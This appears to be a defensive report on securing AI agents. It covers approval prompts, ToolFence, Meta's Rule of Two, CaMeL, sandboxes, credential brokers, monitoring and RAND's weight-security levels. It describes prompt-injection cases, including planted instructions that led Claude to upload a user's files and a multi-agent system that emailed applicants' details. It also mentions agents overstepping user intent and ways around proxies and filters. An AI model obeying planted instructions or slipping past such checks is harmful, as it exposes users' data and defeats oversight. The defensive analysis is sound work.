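The simplest limit is to ask the user for approval before each risky action. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most were presumably harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as they received more requests.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure doesn't measure deliberate attacks, and the classifier may well do worse against an attacker who designs a disguise for it, as in Friendly Fire.

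An agent needs less supervision when its tools can do less. For example, an agent that can only read a database can't delete it. But permission to use a tool may still be too broad if the model chooses the details. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a program that sets those details in advance. If a user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the program records one permitted payment with that recipient and amount. A planted instruction may get the model to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead, but the payment fails because the recipient doesn't match. A second payment to BillPay also fails because the permission covers only one.

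The developers tested ToolFence with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data an agent reads during everyday tasks. The attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, where attacks unfold over many steps, 29.4% still succeeded, down from 76.3%. Part of the remaining risk may come from steps that the first set of permissions left out, which ToolFence can send to a second model for approval. That model can make mistakes.

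### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that an operator can apply before building anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" says an AI agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change data or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication that Copilot had in the EchoLeak attack.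 Willison's test concerns stolen data, while Meta's third property also covers damage such as deleting files.

An email assistant with all three properties can read a stranger's message, search the inbox and send the results to the stranger. Its operator can remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, B by giving it a test mailbox with no private data, or C by having a person check each draft. Each option removes something the operator probably wanted. Meta also lets an agent switch to a different pair of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

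Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it. Counting properties one session at a time can also miss attacks that span sessions. The two Codex runs in OpenAI's workflow for duplicate issues each looked acceptable alone, but the first could leave a file containing instructions that the second would follow. To apply the rule correctly, an operator has to count anything written by an untrusted session as untrustworthy input to the next one.

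### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to let an agent handle private data and strangers' text in the same task. It separates the two jobs that an ordinary agent gives to one model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes:

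1. A privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools. The interpreter stores the summary with a label that records where it came from.
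4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies. One policy might be that private data can go only to people who are allowed to read it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, or influence which branch of the program runs if the program already contains a choice that depends on the notes.

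CaMeL's drawback is that the privileged model has to plan the whole task before any model has read the data. If the notes turn out to be a link to another document, an ordinary agent opens the link, while a CaMeL agent can open it only if its program allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks came from committing to a plan too early. On AssetOpsBench, which tests teams of agents on professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning. In the *ToolFence* tests, CaMeL lowered Qwen3-max's completion rate on AgentDojo from 66.3% to 43.1%, a loss of about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise finish.

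CaMeL cut successful attacks in the AgentDojo test from 21.2% to zero. In a version of that benchmark for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a fall from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models account for almost all of the 12.9% average, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed, and the researchers caution that GPT-5.5 might not resist someone who adapted them. CaMeL's protection is more likely to last because it comes from the structure of the program and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

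In the ToolFence tests, 10% to 35% of attacks still got past CaMeL on three other benchmarks, which included poisoned memories, poisoned tool descriptions and attacks over many steps. CaMeL's privileged model treats tool descriptions as trusted, which probably explains some of these failures.

CaMeL can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then copied the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent's privileged model treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers then sent instructions and data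 through separate channels, which stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

### What the agent can reach

Isolation limits the damage code can do, whoever wrote it. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program inside it take over the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Virtual machines take longer to start than containers and more effort to manage.

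Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code:

| Option | What it confines | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Minimal to low |
| Sandbox runtime | All of Claude Code, including MCP servers and hooks | Low |
| Container | The whole development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | High |
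| Anthropic's cloud sessions | A whole operating system on Anthropic's machines | None, but requires a subscription |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, according to Anthropic, because a command that can't leave the project folder rarely needs a person's consent. But the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the operator has set it to stop. Claude may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. A user can forbid such retries, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could override that choice, much as in the Check Point attacks.

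Codex has stricter default settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent runs with network access off and in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project.

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some had to reach other programs on the computer. Moving the servers gives up more protection than moving the main program, since a hostile server now has the same freedom as any other software the user installs. A virtual machine also can't protect the folder that the user shares with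 it, but Cowork can make that folder read-only or forbid deletions.

An agent in a sandbox with an open network connection can still leak everything it reads. Claude Code's sandbox sends network connections through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hostnames, which starts empty. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its own staff's use of Codex, requiring approval for unfamiliar sites and limiting web searches to stored copies of pages.

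Routing a sandbox's network traffic through a proxy regularly breaks tools. Many database programs ignore the proxy and can't connect, and users who tire of these failures may exempt a whole tool from the sandbox. The proxy also doesn't normally look inside encrypted traffic, so a program might name an approved site to the proxy and use the encrypted part of the request to reach a different site on the same hosting service, which is called domain fronting.

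Data can also leak through an approved site, as Novee showed with download counts on Hugging Face. Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's service because it can't work without the model. An outside researcher put a file in a user's folder containing hidden instructions and the key to the researcher's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was permitted. Anthropic now treats approving a site as allowing everything the site can do. Its new proxy rejects any request to Anthropic without the token issued to the virtual machine making it.

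Package servers deserve the same suspicion, since OpenAI's agents got online through Artifactory.

**Separate environments for untrusted input.** OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines and a separate environment for any users or workloads that must not share data. For a coding agent, the operator would create a new machine for each issue a stranger files and delete the machine afterwards. Builds become slower because nothing carries over from earlier runs. The separation fails if the machines share a cache, a folder or a login. Cline's workflows, OpenAI's Codex workflow and the ExploitGym containers each shared at least one of these.

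### Which credentials the agent holds

Both companies recommend keeping credentials in a broker, a program outside the sandbox, so that the agent has no key to leak. The agent sends its request without a key, and the broker checks the destination and adds the key before forwarding the request. Anthropic suggests this for API keys, and its cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine in the same way.

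Claude Code can also put a placeholder where a program expects a credential, so that ordinary tools keep working. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only for approved sites. It has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which takes extra setup and doesn't work with some ways of signing requests to Amazon's cloud. The operator also has to list each credential, and by default commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files with passwords and keys. OpenAI lets Codex users make particular files unreadable, but likewise any file they forget to list stays readable. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source project, addresses part of this problem by starting the agent without the credentials it would normally inherit from the user's command line. It warns that the agent can still read a secret stored in the project itself.

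A broker prevents an attacker who controls the agent from stealing the GitHub token, but the attacker can still ask the broker to do anything the token allows. This makes the broker another confused deputy, so the token also needs narrow permissions.

Some credentials have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's sandboxes hold a key for connecting to its service, and the agent's code can read it. OpenAI limits the possible damage by making sure the key works only for that connection.

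Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. Short-lived credentials would have helped Cline, which revoked the wrong npm token. But an attacker who controls the agent during the session can use the token before it expires, or request a new one, as in Lisichkin's attack on Google's pipeline.

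### How operators notice misuse

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the harness is a good place to record an agent's activity because the agent's actions pass through it. The record should include what the agent read as well as what it did, or an investigator won't be able to tell whether the agent was hijacked or following legitimate instructions. It also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Such records can contain private messages and source code, so they create a privacy risk.

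Strong isolation can hide an attack from defenders. Companies often install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs, but it can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used by Anthropic's Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Monitoring can also fail when there is no virtual machine, as it did in IBM's tests.

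A planted marker is easy to set up and gives few false alarms. When Anthropic's staff discussed the phishing prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack too, so the staff added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation that would let them notice if an agent picked it up. An operator can do the same with a fake password that no legitimate task needs. The password reveals only an attacker who accesses or uses it, and somebody still has to act on the alarm.

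### Inventory, updates and releases

These limits don't remove flaws from the software that enforces them. Before repairing those, an operator needs an inventory of the packages, model files, MCP servers, skills and harness versions in use, with the person responsible for each. Without one, a company that reads about a poisoned version of LiteLLM can't tell whether it is affected. The build system should produce the inventory automatically, because it goes out of date quickly if agents can install software themselves.

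Installing updates at once closes known flaws, but it would also have installed the malicious releases of Nx and LiteLLM within minutes. Fixing exact versions protected users of LiteLLM's container image from the malicious release, but it also keeps old flaws in place. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before accepting routine releases and to install urgent security fixes immediately after confirming that the maker announced them.

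Signed releases let a computer check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Provenance also records which pipeline built the file. Either check helps only if the operator's software rejects releases that fail it, and npm did not reject the malicious Nx releases. Neither check can detect an attacker who has taken over the real pipeline, because the pipeline will sign whatever they build.

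The operator can require model files to be in the safetensors format and refuse repositories that require running their own code, though neither rule stops a model that someone trained to behave badly.

Finally, a company should publish an address where outsiders can report flaws, assign someone to read the reports every working day, and give that person the authority to switch a workflow off. With these measures, Cline could have acted on Khan's private report before he published it. When a company releases a fix, its advisory should cover every flaw the fix addresses, which the CVE entry for Gemini CLI did not.

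### RAND's five levels for model weights

A laboratory also has to protect the model itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards, and the maker can't take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
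| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and company insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The levels are defined by type of attacker because a measure that stops one attacker can be useless against another. RAND's researchers thought reaching SL5 would take years of further work and help from governments.

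Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the secure network. If the limit is one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes a million seconds, or more than 11 days, while a password would get out in an instant.

Laboratories' public claims are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among more than 100 measures and said the protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That sounds closest to SL3. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework as recommendations for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this doesn't show that the company meets them. OpenAI uses its own categories. Outsiders can't check the companies' descriptions of their security the way a customer can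 check a signed release. The July intrusion gives some reason to doubt them, since OpenAI moved the internal model's files into restricted storage only afterwards.

### Official guidance and what is binding

Most guidance on AI agents is voluntary, including the Frontier Model Forum's summary of emerging practice. The Forum, an industry body, recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, asking a person to confirm irreversible actions, and testing unfamiliar tools in a sandbox before they touch real data. It also acknowledges that confirmation requests may create only the illusion of oversight if users approve them without reading.

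The Forum points to older standards from NIST, the US standards agency, for securing the machines and accounts around a model. These include its Cybersecurity Framework and its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. US federal agencies have to apply the catalogue, but private companies only have to if a contract or a regulator requires it. Similarly, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which now includes one in Artifactory, but the list is advice for everyone else.

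Anthropic refers its readers to two newer efforts that deal directly with agents. The first is Australian-led guidance from six government agencies, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on adopting agents. It isn't binding on companies. The second is a NIST project on agents' identity and authorisation, which addresses a gap in existing login systems. Those systems are designed for predictable programs that each act for one known person or machine. If an agent uses its owner's login, the service it contacts can't tell which of them made a request. If the agent has its own login, someone has to decide which of the owner's permissions it gets.

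The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, though "adequately" leaves a lot to judgement. Because the duty falls on the model's maker, a small company that connects the model to its build pipeline gets little direct protection from it.

### A hostile issue, one control at a time

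Suppose a company's build pipeline runs an agent that reads each new public issue, replies to it and proposes a fix. The agent can run any command and connect to any website. Its machine holds the model's API key, a GitHub token that can change the code, and a token for publishing releases. A stranger posts an issue with hidden instructions to collect these credentials and send them out. In the table, the injection is assumed to work eventually, and each row includes the controls from the rows above it.

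| Control added | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Steal all three credentials and publish a malicious release to every customer |
| A filter on incoming issues | The same, after more attempts |
| Publishing moved to a separate workflow with no shared files or cache | Steal the model key and the GitHub token, and change the code |
| A broker outside the machine holds both credentials | Change the code through the broker while the agent runs, and run up the bill for the model |
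| The broker allows only a reply to this issue and a proposed fix | Post misleading replies, propose a harmful fix, and send out any file on the machine |
| A new virtual machine for each issue, deleted afterwards | The same, but only until the run ends |
| Outbound traffic only through the broker | Leak files through the public reply |
| Only public code on the machine | Mislead readers, propose a harmful fix and waste money |
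| A spending limit, and an alert for unusual requests | The same, with smaller losses and a better chance of discovery |

The filter is worth having because it stops careless attackers, but it doesn't change the worst outcome. Moving the publishing token brings the largest improvement, and the company loses almost nothing by doing it because an agent that answers issues never needed the token. When the broker holds the other two credentials, the attacker can't keep them after the run ends.

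The seventh row is easy to overlook because the company has closed every route to the internet except the one the agent needs for its work. A secret can still leak through a public reply as easily as through a website. A filter on replies might catch a password, but an attacker can ask the model to encode it first. Keeping private files off the machine is more reliable, and it leaves the agent with properties A and C, in Meta's terms, but not B.

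These limits make the agent worse at its job. For example, it can't download a package to reproduce a bug. The company could store common packages in the virtual machine beforehand, but it would have to update them regularly, and the agent still couldn't investigate some bugs. If the company provides a package server instead, that server becomes part of the barrier and needs the same care as the broker.

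Harmful fixes remain a risk, and IBM's tests suggested that a false bug report may be enough to produce one. The company can test each proposed fix on a separate machine without credentials, but tests mostly show whether code works. Before merging a fix, someone who knows the project has to read it and ask whether the reported bug was real.
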